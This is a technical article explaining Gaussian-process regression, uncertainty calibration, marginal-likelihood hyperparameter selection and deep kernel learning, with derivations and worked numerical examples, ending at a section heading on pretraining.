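# Gaussian-process regression with neural-network mean and kernel functions, and how far its uncertainty can be trusted

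## Gaussian-process regression and what calibrated uncertainty means

Gaussian-process regression is a statistical method for predicting a number from one or more inputs. Given a set of measured input–output pairs, it computes a prediction and an error bar for any new input. The basic theory goes back to Norbert Wiener and Andrey Kolmogorov in the 1940s. Geologists know the method as kriging, after the South African mining engineer D. G. Krige. Machine-learning researchers took it up in the 1990s, and their usual textbook is Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006).

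Before seeing any data, the user picks a mean function, which gives the expected output at each input, and a kernel, which sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. Since 2007 researchers have built one or both out of neural networks, hoping to gain flexibility and keep the error bars. Researchers disagree about whether the error bars stay right after this change, partly because an error bar can be right in different senses.

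### The prior

The model treats each observed output as an unknown function plus noise:

$$y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_n^2).$$

The noise terms are independent and share one noise variance, $\sigma_n^2$. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over the function $f$, with the property that the values of $f$ at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Means and covariances determine a joint Gaussian completely, so two functions determine the whole process:

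$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x)], \qquad k(x,x') = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

These are the mean function and the kernel. Both belong to the prior, and the review *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) advises choosing them to reflect what one already believes about $f$. In practice many people set $m$ to zero and reach for the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

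The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far the function typically varies from its mean. The textbook's chapter *Regression* informally describes the length scale $\ell$ as about how far one has to move along the input axis before the function can change much. The prior correlation between two outputs is 0.61 when their inputs are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three. With several input variables, each can have its own length scale.

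Functions from this prior are very smooth and have little other structure. *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation* (2013) calls such GPs "simply smoothing devices" because the length scale is the only covariance structure they can learn from data. This is a serious handicap when closeness in raw input space means little, as when two photographs of the same face are compared pixel by pixel, and it is the main reason for putting a neural network in the kernel.

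### The posterior

Conditioning the prior on data gives another GP. Write $X$ and $\mathbf{y}$ for the training inputs and outputs, $K$ for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and $\mathbf{k}_*$ for the vector of kernel values between a new input $x_*$ and each training input. The posterior mean and variance of $f(x_*)$ are

$$\mu(x_*) = m(x_*) + \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} \big(\mathbf{y} - m(X)\big),$$

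$$v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}_*.$$

The residuals $\mathbf{y} - m(X)$ are the differences between the observed outputs and the mean function. The inverse matrix adjusts their weights for noise and redundancy, so two measurements at nearly the same place count for little more than one. The vector $\mathbf{k}_*$ then gives the most weight to the training points closest to $x_*$ under the kernel. The prediction is the mean function at $x_*$ plus a weighted sum of the residuals. Its variance is the prior variance at $x_*$ minus the part explained by the training inputs.

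For example, with a single observation and $\sigma_f = 1$, $\ell = 1$ and $\sigma_n = 0.1$, the prediction at the observed input moves 99% of the way from the mean function to the measured value, and the standard deviation of $f$ drops from 1 to 0.10. One length scale away, the prediction moves by 60% of the residual and the standard deviation is 0.80. Three length scales away, the observation has almost no effect.

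### What the error bars depend on

The outputs $\mathbf{y}$ appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. Once the hyperparameters are set (the length scale, the two variances, and anything else that fixes the prior and the noise), the width of the error bar depends only on where the inputs lie. Changing a measured output from 1 to 50 shifts the predicted curve sharply but leaves the width of every error bar the same. So if the kernel is wrong, the error bars are wrong too, and even very surprising data will not correct them.

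The variance formula also doesn't contain the mean function. A fixed $m$ shifts the centre of the interval but doesn't change its width. *Regression* shows that if the mean function has coefficients with a prior, averaging over them adds a non-negative term to the variance. A neural network trained and then frozen as the mean function adds no such term, so the formula treats it as known exactly.

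Data affect the width of the error bars indirectly, through the choice of hyperparameters. The usual criterion is the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the observed outputs after averaging over all functions in the prior. *Regression* gives an example with points sampled from a GP with $\ell = 1$ and noise standard deviation 0.1. Rasmussen and Williams first fixed the length scale at 0.3 and chose the remaining hyperparameters using the marginal likelihood. The fitted noise fell to 0.00005, the curve followed every point closely, and the error bars grew large between points. With the length scale fixed at 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89, and the model fitted the same points as a slow trend with heavy noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings than for either alternative, which is reassuring, but the candidates all came from the correct kernel family.

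Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, studied whether a 95% credible set contains the true function. The set is a ball of functions around the posterior mean that holds 95% of the posterior probability. They analysed an idealised, continuous version of regression with a slightly modified squared-exponential prior, and chose its scale using the marginal likelihood. For a large class of functions with limited smoothness, the selected prior is too smooth, and the probability that the set contains the true function tends to zero as data accumulate, even if the ball is enlarged by any constant factor. For analytic functions, which are far smoother, enlarging the ball by some constant factor makes this probability tend to one. These theorems concern whole functions in the limit of plentiful data, so they don't quantify the error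 at any single input, but simulations in the paper showed the same pattern in ordinary regression with small samples.

### Epistemic uncertainty and noise

The variance $v(x_*)$ describes uncertainty about the function. A new measurement at $x_*$ also carries noise, so the variance of the outcome $y_*$ is

$$\sigma_*^2 = v(x_*) + \sigma_n^2.$$

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, derive the same split for probabilistic models in general from the law of total variance. The first part is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the function, which more data would reduce. The second, often called aleatoric uncertainty, would remain even if we knew $f$ perfectly. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, points out that measuring an additional feature can reduce this second part by making apparent noise predictable.

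More data reduce epistemic uncertainty only if they come from the right place. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a small example. All training inputs are at $x=0$, where the labels are fair coin flips, and the label at $x=1$ equals a hidden bit. A million flips at 0 give no information about the bit, but one observation at 1 reveals it. Young also builds a GP version, with two candidate kernels that agree wherever the training data lie and differ in amplitude at the query point. More data from the training region cannot distinguish them, and on average slightly increase the epistemic part of the uncertainty, measured by the information that the kernel's identity carries about the outcome. With one fixed kernel, by contrast, an extra observation can never raise $v(x_*)$. The reported variance therefore excludes any doubt about the kernel, and that doubt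 matters most away from the data.

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty works well enough for GP regression with Gaussian noise, because each has its own term in the predictive variance. Some researchers would drop the distinction altogether; *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that it has become overloaded and confusing.

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Training on squared error produces one set of weights, and therefore one function, which returns a single number for each input. This leaves no spread of alternative functions from which to compute epistemic uncertainty. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) give this lack of reliable uncertainty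 as a reason to combine neural networks with GPs.

### Calibration and its measures

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the observed frequency. For a GP, the 95% interval for an outcome is $\mu(x_*) \pm 1.96\,\sigma_*$, where $\sigma_*$ includes the noise, and its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside. If only 80 of 100 test outcomes fall within their 95% intervals, the model is overconfident. Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because if the intervals were right and the outcomes independent, the count would average 95 with a standard deviation of about 2. If the errors are Gaussian, their true standard deviation is about one and a half times the stated one.

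One confidence level can mislead, so Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, check many. A model is calibrated in their sense if, for every $p$ between 0 and 1, a fraction $p$ of outcomes falls below the predicted $p$-quantile. Calibration error condenses the check into one number. Pick levels $p_1,\dots,p_m$, record the observed fractions $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_m$, and average the gaps:

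$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |p_j - \hat p_j|.$$

Papers summarize these gaps differently, so their figures are often not comparable. Kuleshov and colleagues, for example, add up the squared gaps. In a demonstration from Uncertainty Toolbox, an open-source software library, the same overconfident predictions have a mean absolute gap of 0.194 and a root-mean-square gap of 0.218. The library's underconfident example has a similar mean absolute gap, 0.207, so readers can't tell from that number alone whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide.

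A forecast can also be well calibrated and still useless. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated a weather-like process in which a visible state $\mu_t$ varies from day to day with variance 1, and the outcome varies around that state, also with variance 1. One forecaster uses the state and predicts $\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, 1)$. Another ignores it and predicts $\mathcal{N}(0, 2)$ every day. Both are calibrated, but they differ in sharpness, the concentration of the predictive distributions, which Kuleshov and colleagues measure by the average predicted variance (lower is sharper). Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. The calibration requirement is necessary because anyone can make forecasts sharper by shrinking the error bars.

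Predictive log-likelihood scores both qualities at once. It is the log of the density that the model assigned to the outcome that occurred, and for a Gaussian prediction its negative is

$$-\log p(y_*) = \tfrac12 \log(2\pi\sigma_*^2) + \frac{(y_* - \mu(x_*))^2}{2\sigma_*^2}.$$

The first term penalizes wide intervals, and the second penalizes misses, more heavily when the interval is narrower. In the weather example, the forecaster who uses the state averages 1.42 and the one who ignores it averages 1.77, where lower is better. But the score combines accuracy with calibration, so a better log-likelihood does not prove that the error bars are better. A third forecaster who uses the state but claims a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1 would average 1.48. This is better than the score of the perfectly calibrated forecaster who ignores the state, even though the third forecaster's 95% intervals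 would contain only 88% of outcomes.

### Right on average, wrong in one region

All these measures average over test inputs, so they can hide miscalibration in particular regions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test points lie in a region with dense training data and 100 in a sparse one, and the 95% intervals contain 882 outcomes in the dense region (98%) and 68 in the sparse one (68%). Total coverage is then 950 out of 1,000, or exactly 95%, even though the intervals are too wide in the dense region and much too narrow in the sparse one.

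Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, give the example of a lender whose credit-risk forecasts are too high for one gender and too low for the other but still pass the overall check. A stricter definition, group calibration, requires the right frequencies within each of several groups chosen in advance, and individual calibration requires them at every single input. Zhao and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, no finite data set is enough to verify that a forecaster with one fixed distribution per input is individually calibrated. Each exact input appears at most once, and a single outcome cannot confirm a whole distribution. Confidence in a GP's error bar at a particular input therefore depends on assumptions about the function, most of which are encoded in the kernel.

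Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or tasks met in use and those seen in training, exposes the hidden regional error. If the model above receives cases split evenly between its two regions, its coverage drops from 95% to 83%, although neither the model nor the function has changed. Haußmann and colleagues warn that most methods for quantifying uncertainty are calibrated only when test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

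GPs have some protection when the inputs move away from the training data. Under the squared-exponential kernel, $\mathbf{k}_*$ goes to zero far from every training point, so the prediction returns to $m(x_*)$ and the standard deviation of $f$ returns to $\sigma_f$. The interval there comes entirely from the prior, so it is only as good as the mean function, the signal variance and the kernel's measure of distance. GPs have no protection when the inputs stay the same but their relation to the output changes, as with a sensor that drifts out of calibration, because $v(x_*)$ depends on the positions of the inputs, which have not changed.

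## The closed-form marginal likelihood, 1978 to 2006

Setting hyperparameters by maximising the marginal likelihood predates the machine-learning work on GPs. Snelson (2006), in *Tutorial*, dates GPs for general regression to O'Hagan (1978); kriging had dealt only with two or three input dimensions. Neal (1997), in *Monte Carlo Implementation of Gaussian Process Models for Bayesian Regression and Classification*, also credits O'Hagan, and cites Mardia and Marshall (1984) for fitting the hyperparameters by maximum likelihood in spatial statistics. Few people outside that field used GPs for regression in those years. Neal suspects this was because of the computation required, which may have limited data sets to fewer than about a hundred cases in the 1970s.

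In *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), MacKay brought neural-network researchers the argument that the marginal likelihood guards against overfitting. He called this quantity the "evidence" and used it to compare models of noisy data. He credited the framework to Gull and Skilling, and its foundation to the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who published in 1939. In *Gaussian Processes for Regression* (1996), Williams and Rasmussen applied GPs to problems with up to 16 inputs and stressed that maximum likelihood could set the hyperparameters. For a closely related method, Poggio and colleagues had suggested cross-validation, which scores a model on held-out data. Rasmussen and Williams's 2006 textbook has a full chapter on the subject, titled *Model Selection and Adaptation of Hyperparameters*.

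### Integrating out the function

Fix the hyperparameters $\theta$, and write $\mathbf{f}$ for the unknown function values at the $n$ training inputs. The marginal likelihood is then the integral

$$p(\mathbf{y}\mid X,\theta) = \int \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{y};\, \mathbf{f},\, \sigma_n^2 I)\;\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f};\, \mathbf{m},\, K)\, d\mathbf{f}, \qquad \mathbf{m} = m(X).$$

Each factor is the exponential of a quadratic in $\mathbf{f}$. Adding the two quadratics and completing the square gives

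$$\frac{|\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{f}|^2}{\sigma_n^2} + (\mathbf{f}-\mathbf{m})^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{f}-\mathbf{m}) = (\mathbf{f}-\boldsymbol\mu)^\top (K^{-1}+\sigma_n^{-2}I)(\mathbf{f}-\boldsymbol\mu) + (\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}),$$

where $\boldsymbol\mu$ is the posterior mean at the training inputs. On the right, $\mathbf{f}$ appears only in the first part, which is the exponent of a Gaussian and integrates to a known constant. What remains is a Gaussian density in $\mathbf{y}$:

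$$\mathbf{y} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{m},\, K + \sigma_n^2 I).$$

A shorter derivation of the same result uses the fact that the outputs are the sum of two independent Gaussian vectors, the function values and the noise, so their means and covariances add.

With $C = K + \sigma_n^2 I$, the logarithm is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid X,\theta) = \underbrace{-\tfrac12 (\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})^\top C^{-1} (\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})}_{\text{data-fit term}} \; \underbrace{-\,\tfrac12 \log |C|}_{\text{complexity penalty}} \; - \; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

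The data-fit term is low when the outputs deviate from the mean function in ways that are unlikely under the prior. The complexity penalty depends on the determinant of $C$, which measures the volume of output vectors that are plausible under the prior. The mean function enters only the data-fit term, so the formula does not penalize a complicated mean function.

The integral is also the constant that normalises the posterior over $\mathbf{f}$, so Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, writes it as $Z$, the usual symbol for a partition function. Under that name, the integral later became a training objective in learning theory.

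### An example with two observations

Take two inputs, a mean function of zero, signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.1, and let $r$ be the prior correlation between the two function values. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & r \\ r & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |C| = 1.21 - r^2.$$

Under a squared-exponential kernel, $r = 0.9$ means the length scale is about 2.2 times the distance between the inputs, and $r$ near 0 means the length scale is much shorter than that distance. Suppose the outputs are either $(1, 0.8)$ or $(1, -0.8)$.

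| Outputs | $r$ | Data-fit term | Complexity penalty | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | 0 | −0.75 | −0.10 | −2.68 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.9 | −0.46 | +0.46 | −1.83 |
| (1, −0.8) | 0 | −0.75 | −0.10 | −2.68 |
| (1, −0.8) | 0.9 | −4.06 | +0.46 | −5.43 |

The totals include the constant, −1.84, and all entries are rounded. Raising $r$ from 0 to 0.9 improves the penalty by 0.55 regardless of the outputs, so the data-fit term determines whether the marginal likelihood rises or falls. It rises by a factor of 2.3 when the outputs agree and falls by a factor of about 16 when they disagree.

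By the chain rule of probability, the marginal likelihood of two outputs is the density of the first times the density of the second given the first. After an output of 1, the model with $r = 0.9$ predicts 0.82 for the second, with a standard deviation of 0.60. A second output of 0.8 almost matches this prediction, while −0.8 is 2.7 standard deviations away. The uncorrelated model's prediction for the second output doesn't depend on the first. It predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1.05 both times, so it gives 0.8 and −0.8 the same moderate density.

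### Gradients, Cholesky factors and cost

To maximise the marginal likelihood by gradient ascent one needs its slope in each hyperparameter. Let $\boldsymbol\alpha = C^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})$. For a hyperparameter $\theta_j$ of the kernel or the noise,

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \theta_j} = \tfrac12\, \boldsymbol\alpha^\top \frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta_j}\, \boldsymbol\alpha - \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}\!\left(C^{-1}\frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta_j}\right),$$

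and for a parameter $\phi$ of the mean function the slope is $(\partial \mathbf{m}/\partial\phi)^\top \boldsymbol\alpha$. Williams (2006), in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, traces the kernel formula to his 1996 paper with Rasmussen, but Neal cites Mardia and Marshall's 1984 paper for it.

In the two-point example, the slope in $r$ at $r = 0$ is the product of the two outputs divided by 1.21, which is +0.66 when the outputs agree and −0.66 when they disagree. For larger data sets, the slope in the prior covariance between points $i$ and $j$ is $\alpha_i\alpha_j - (C^{-1})_{ij}$, so a gradient step tends to raise the covariance of points whose weighted residuals share a sign. If a neural network produces the kernel, the chain rule uses these slopes to compute the slope in each network weight.

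Programs rarely invert $C$ from scratch. They first compute its Cholesky factor, the lower-triangular matrix $L$ with $LL^\top = C$. Because $L$ is triangular, a program can solve $L\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}$ one entry at a time from the top, and then $L^\top\boldsymbol\alpha = \mathbf{z}$ from the bottom. The two terms follow directly:

$$-\tfrac12(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})^\top C^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}) = -\tfrac12\sum_i z_i^2, \qquad -\tfrac12\log|C| = -\sum_i \log L_{ii}.$$

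Summing logarithms also avoids underflow. With 1,000 points and diagonal entries near 0.3, the determinant is about $10^{-1046}$, too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent.

The diagonal entry $L_{ii}$ is the standard deviation of the model's prediction of output $i$ from the outputs before it, and $z_i$ is the error of that prediction in standard deviations. In the example with $r = 0.9$, $L_{22}$ is the 0.60 found above. The complexity penalty therefore increases as the predictions get wider, and the data-fit term increases as their errors, measured in standard deviations, get larger, just as in the log score for a single forecast.

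Factorising $C$ takes about $n^3/6$ operations, and storing it takes $n^2$ numbers. A thousand points need about 170 million operations and 8 megabytes, and ten thousand need 170 billion operations and 800 megabytes. Every change to the kernel or the noise changes $C$, so the program must factorise it again at each step of the optimisation. Once the program has $C^{-1}$, each further kernel hyperparameter adds only about $n^2$ operations to the gradient, though Neal found that with about 100 cases and many inputs these could take most of the time. Afterwards, each prediction takes about $n$ operations for the mean and about $n^2$ for the variance.

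In 1996, Williams and Rasmussen thought Gaussian-process regression was feasible for a few hundred data points on the workstations of the time. A year later, Neal put the limit at a thousand or more. By 2013, approximations that summarise the data with a smaller set of "inducing" variables had scaled to millions of points, but they maximise a lower bound on the marginal likelihood instead of the marginal likelihood itself.

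Rounding error can also cause problems when two inputs nearly coincide, because two rows of $K$ are then nearly equal and the matrix is close to singular. The noise variance on the diagonal usually prevents this. In models without it, Neal adds a small constant, called jitter, to the diagonal and reports that this seldom affects the statistics much.

### Noise that is not Gaussian

The derivation worked because both factors in the integral were Gaussian in $\mathbf{f}$. Suppose instead that each output is a yes or a no, and that the model turns the function value into a probability with the logistic curve, $p(y_i = 1 \mid f_i) = 1/(1+e^{-f_i})$. The marginal likelihood becomes

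$$p(\mathbf{y}\mid X,\theta) = \int \prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i \mid f_i)\; \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f};\, \mathbf{m},\, K)\, d\mathbf{f},$$

an $n$-dimensional integral with no closed form. Williams lists two approximations. Laplace's method finds the most probable $\mathbf{f}$ and fits a Gaussian to the posterior there, using its curvature. Expectation propagation replaces each factor $p(y_i \mid f_i)$ with a Gaussian one and adjusts these in turn until their means and variances are consistent with the exact factors. Neal draws random samples of $\mathbf{f}$ and the hyperparameters together, which is exact in the long run but slow. With either of Williams's methods, the user maximises an approximation, and any error in it carries over to the hyperparameters and the error bars.

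Regression has the same difficulty when the data contain outliers. A point five noise standard deviations from the curve lowers a Gaussian log density by 12.5 relative to its peak, but lowers that of a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same scale by only 5.0. Fitting a Gaussian model can reduce this loss by raising the noise variance, which widens the intervals at every input because of one bad measurement. Student-t noise avoids this but loses the closed form. Neal treats Student-t noise as Gaussian noise whose variance differs from case to case, and samples those variances. Given the variances, the Gaussian formulas apply again. The width of the error bars then depends on the outputs as well as the inputs, because a surprising output is evidence that its measurement was noisy.

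### Occam's razor

A flexible model can always fit the data at least as well as a simpler special case of it, so choosing by best fit alone leads to overfitting. MacKay argued that the marginal likelihood corrects for this without any added penalty. He reasoned that each model's total probability over all possible data sets is one, so a model that can produce many kinds of data set must give each of them a low density. If a simpler model also predicts the kind of data observed, it gives them a higher density and so has the higher marginal likelihood.

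The two-point example fits this account. Contours of the prior density over output pairs are circles at $r = 0$ and narrow ellipses along the diagonal at $r = 0.9$, where they enclose 57% as much area. The correlated model concentrates its prior on a smaller range of output pairs and assigns higher density to the pairs in that range.

MacKay also gave an approximate formula for models with parameters. If the data narrow a parameter $w$ from a prior range $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$ to a posterior range $\Delta_{\text{post}}$, then

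$$\text{evidence} \;\approx\; \text{best-fit likelihood} \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{post}}}{\Delta_{\text{prior}}}.$$

He called the ratio the Occam factor. If a parameter could have lain anywhere in a range of 10, and the data narrow it to within 0.1, this factor divides the best-fit likelihood by 100. Adding the parameter is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the best-fit log-likelihood by more than 4.6. The penalty is larger for parameters that need fine tuning than for those where a rough value will do.

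Williams and Rasmussen tested this kind of selection on a simulated robot arm with 200 training examples. Two inputs determined the arm's position. Four more were distractors, of which two were noisy copies of the real inputs and two were random numbers. Each input had its own length scale, and the model for each output had eight hyperparameters in all. For one of the outputs, maximising the marginal likelihood gave the real inputs length scales of about 2 and the random inputs length scales above 600, which in effect removed the random inputs from the model. Adding the four distractors raised the test error only from 1.126 to 1.138, where 1.0 was the theoretical minimum. This is good evidence that the method can discard useless inputs when the kernel suits the function and there are 25 training examples for each hyperparameter.

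Results are less certain when the model matches the data poorly. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, reported a good correlation between the evidence and performance on new data "for learning models well matched to a problem". Williams contrasts the marginal likelihood with leave-one-out cross-validation, in which the model predicts each output from all the others. The marginal likelihood gives the probability of the data if the model's assumptions hold, while cross-validation estimates predictive performance whether or not they do, and so should be more robust to a wrong model. On a larger robot-arm data set with 44,484 training examples, the two criteria gave similar accuracy and log scores, and the marginal likelihood was quicker to optimise.

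MacKay discussed another exception, which he credited to the physicist E. T. Jaynes. The "Sure Thing" hypothesis holds that the data had to be exactly what they turned out to be, so its evidence is enormous. MacKay answered that Sure Thing is one of an immense class of similar hypotheses, each of which should get a tiny prior probability, and that people rarely propose such models seriously.

A GP with a free mean function can come close to putting all its probability on the observed outputs. If $m$ passes through both outputs in the two-point example, and the total variance of each output is reduced to 0.01 with no correlation, the log marginal likelihood rises to 2.77. This is far above any value in the table, and it grows without limit as the variance goes to zero. The complexity penalty contributes to the problem because it increases the likelihood as the variance shrinks. Choosing a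 simple mean function, or zero, usually prevents this.

### Type-II maximum likelihood

A fully Bayesian treatment would put a prior on the hyperparameters too, and average the predictions over their posterior:

$$p(y_* \mid \mathbf{y}) = \int p(y_* \mid \mathbf{y}, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathbf{y})\, d\theta, \qquad p(\theta\mid\mathbf{y}) \propto p(\mathbf{y}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

Type-II maximum likelihood replaces this average with the single value of $\theta$ that maximises $p(\mathbf{y}\mid\theta)$, so it averages over functions but not over priors. Hyperparameters therefore incur no Occam factor. The one-at-a-time reading of the marginal likelihood also becomes less convincing, because the prior used to predict each output has been fitted to all of them. MacKay had noted that ranking models by evidence alone is equivalent to using maximum likelihood for parameters.

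Type-II maximum likelihood can make error bars too narrow even when it fits only one hyperparameter. With outputs $(1, 0.8)$, the marginal likelihood keeps rising as $r$ goes to 1, where its logarithm is −1.54. Under the squared-exponential kernel, $r = 1$ means an infinite length scale, so every function in the chosen prior is constant. The fitted model then predicts 0.86 at every input, however remote, with a standard deviation of 0.22 for the function. Two measurements are too few to justify this confidence. If all values of $r$ between 0 and 1 were equally likely beforehand, these outputs would leave a 38% probability that $r$ is below 0.5, which type-II maximum likelihood ignores.

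Neal conjectured that measuring the same region more densely gives only limited information about the hyperparameters, unless the function has fractal detail at every scale. If he is right, then without such detail some doubt about the prior would remain however many points one collects in that region.

The marginal likelihood can also have several peaks, which Williams describes as different interpretations of the data, such as a wiggly function with little noise or a smooth one with a lot. An optimiser converges to only one of them. Williams and Rasmussen advised starting it from several random positions, which helps to find the highest peak but still leaves out the others.

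They also tried averaging over hyperparameters instead of maximising. They sampled the hyperparameters with hybrid Monte Carlo, which moves through hyperparameter space like a particle with momentum, and averaged the predictive distributions from 200 samples. On data sets of 80 to 256 training examples, sampling took between seven and a half minutes and an hour on a computer of the time. For the robot arm, the results were similar to those from maximisation. Neal agreed that the two approaches often give similar results, but added that the fully Bayesian one may be more robust "when the models are elaborate".

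Rasmussen and Williams similarly warn in their textbook that type-II maximum likelihood can overfit, especially when there are many hyperparameters. But Rasmussen's 2022 lecture slides list as a key point that "Occam's razor is automatic and avoids overfitting". The two statements are compatible if the slides are about the function, which the method integrates out, and the warning is about the hyperparameters, which the method chooses by maximisation.

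The difference was often small for the models of the time. The model for the larger robot-arm problem had 23 hyperparameters, one for every 1,900 training examples, and the most elaborate models Neal had in mind had several dozen. A neural network inside the kernel can easily have more weights than there are data points, and each weight is a hyperparameter.

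## Neural networks inside the kernel, 1996 to 2016

The first link between neural networks and GPs avoided the problem of too many hyperparameters by averaging over the weights instead of fitting them. Take a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units,

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\, h(\mathbf{u}_j^\top x),$$

and give every weight an independent Gaussian prior, with variance $\omega^2/H$ for each output weight $v_j$. As $H$ grows, the output becomes a sum of many small independent terms, so its values at any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian. Neal proved this in his 1995 doctoral thesis, and Williams soon found the kernel in closed form for hidden units shaped like the error function. In general the kernel is $\sigma_b^2 + \omega^2\, \mathbb{E}[h(\mathbf{u}^\top x)\,h(\mathbf{u}^\top x')]$, where the average runs over the prior for $\mathbf{u}$. It has a few prior variances to set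 and no individual weights, and others have since derived such kernels for deep, convolutional and transformer networks. But it cannot learn features. When a finite network trains, its hidden units change until inputs with similar outputs produce similar hidden values. In the infinite limit, the data can adjust a few variances but not what the hidden units respond to.

Researchers who wanted learned features put a finite neural network inside the kernel and fitted its weights. Others had used this approach since 2007, but its usual name comes from *Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2016). The paper opens with a question MacKay asked in 1998, when many researchers were turning from neural networks to GPs: "Have we thrown the baby out with the bathwater?"

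### The deep kernel

A neural network $g$ with weights $w$ turns each input into a vector of features, and a standard kernel $k_0$ compares the features:

$$k(x,x') = k_0\big(g(x;w),\, g(x';w)\big).$$

The network is the feature map and $k_0$ is the base kernel. Deep kernel learning (DKL) trains the two together as one GP kernel.

A kernel is valid only if it never implies a negative variance. For any inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any numbers $c_1,\dots,c_n$, it must satisfy

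$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i c_i f(x_i)\Big) = \sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, k(x_i,x_j) \ge 0,$$

a property called positive semi-definiteness. The deep kernel has it for every network. Write $z_i = g(x_i;w)$, and the sum becomes $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, k_0(z_i,z_j)$. This is the variance that the base kernel gives to the same combination at the points $z_i$, so it cannot be negative. The argument assumes nothing about $g$, which need not be smooth, invertible or even trained. Calandra, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Manifold Gaussian Processes for Regression*, credit the result to MacKay.

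The network may also map two different inputs to the same features. The kernel is still valid, but the model then assigns probability one to the function having the same value at both inputs. Later researchers used the term "feature collapse" for the harmful form of this.

Such a kernel is useful for modelling a function with a jump. Suppose $f$ steps from 0 to 1 at $x=0$, and $g$ is a steep S-shaped curve that maps negative inputs to nearly 0 and positive ones to nearly 1. With a squared-exponential base kernel of length scale 0.3 applied to $g(x)$, the prior correlation between $f(-0.5)$ and $f(0.5)$ is 0.004, and the correlation between $f(0.5)$ and $f(3)$ is almost 1. No single length scale on the raw inputs could do this, since −0.5 is closer to 0.5 than 3 is. But $f(0.5)$ and $f(300)$ are also almost perfectly correlated, so one measurement at 0.5 gives a narrow error bar at 300. Predictions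 now return to the prior only where the network's features, rather than the raw inputs, are far from those of the data.

### From the marginal likelihood to the weights

The log marginal likelihood $L$ keeps its closed form, and the weights $w$ simply join the hyperparameters. One step of training goes as follows:

1. Pass all $n$ training inputs through the network to get the features $z_1,\dots,z_n$.
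2. Compute $K$ from the features with the base kernel, add the noise variance to the diagonal to get $C$, and factorise $C$.
3. Compute $L$ and its slope in every entry of $K$.
4. Convert these into slopes in the features, and then, by ordinary backpropagation, into slopes in the weights.
5. Move the weights, length scales and variances a small step uphill together.

The fourth step is the chain rule. For a squared-exponential base kernel it gives

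$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_i \Big(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial w}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{\ell^2}\sum_j \big[\alpha_i\alpha_j - (C^{-1})_{ij}\big]\, K_{ij}\,(z_j - z_i),$$

with $\boldsymbol\alpha = C^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})$ as before. Each training point pulls the features of another towards its own when the bracket is positive and pushes them away when it is negative. Take the earlier example of two observations with noise variance 0.1, and set their prior correlation to 0.6. The bracket is +0.95 when the outputs are $(1, 0.8)$, so the two features move together. It is −2.53 when they are $(1, -0.8)$, so they move apart. The factor $K_{ij}$ makes the force vanish between points that are already far apart in feature space, which may be one reason why a good starting point for the network helps.

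An ordinary network's loss is a sum over examples, so a small random batch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. The marginal likelihood is not such a sum, because $C^{-1}$ links every example to every other. Exact training therefore needs the whole data set at every step.

### Pretraining on unlabelled faces

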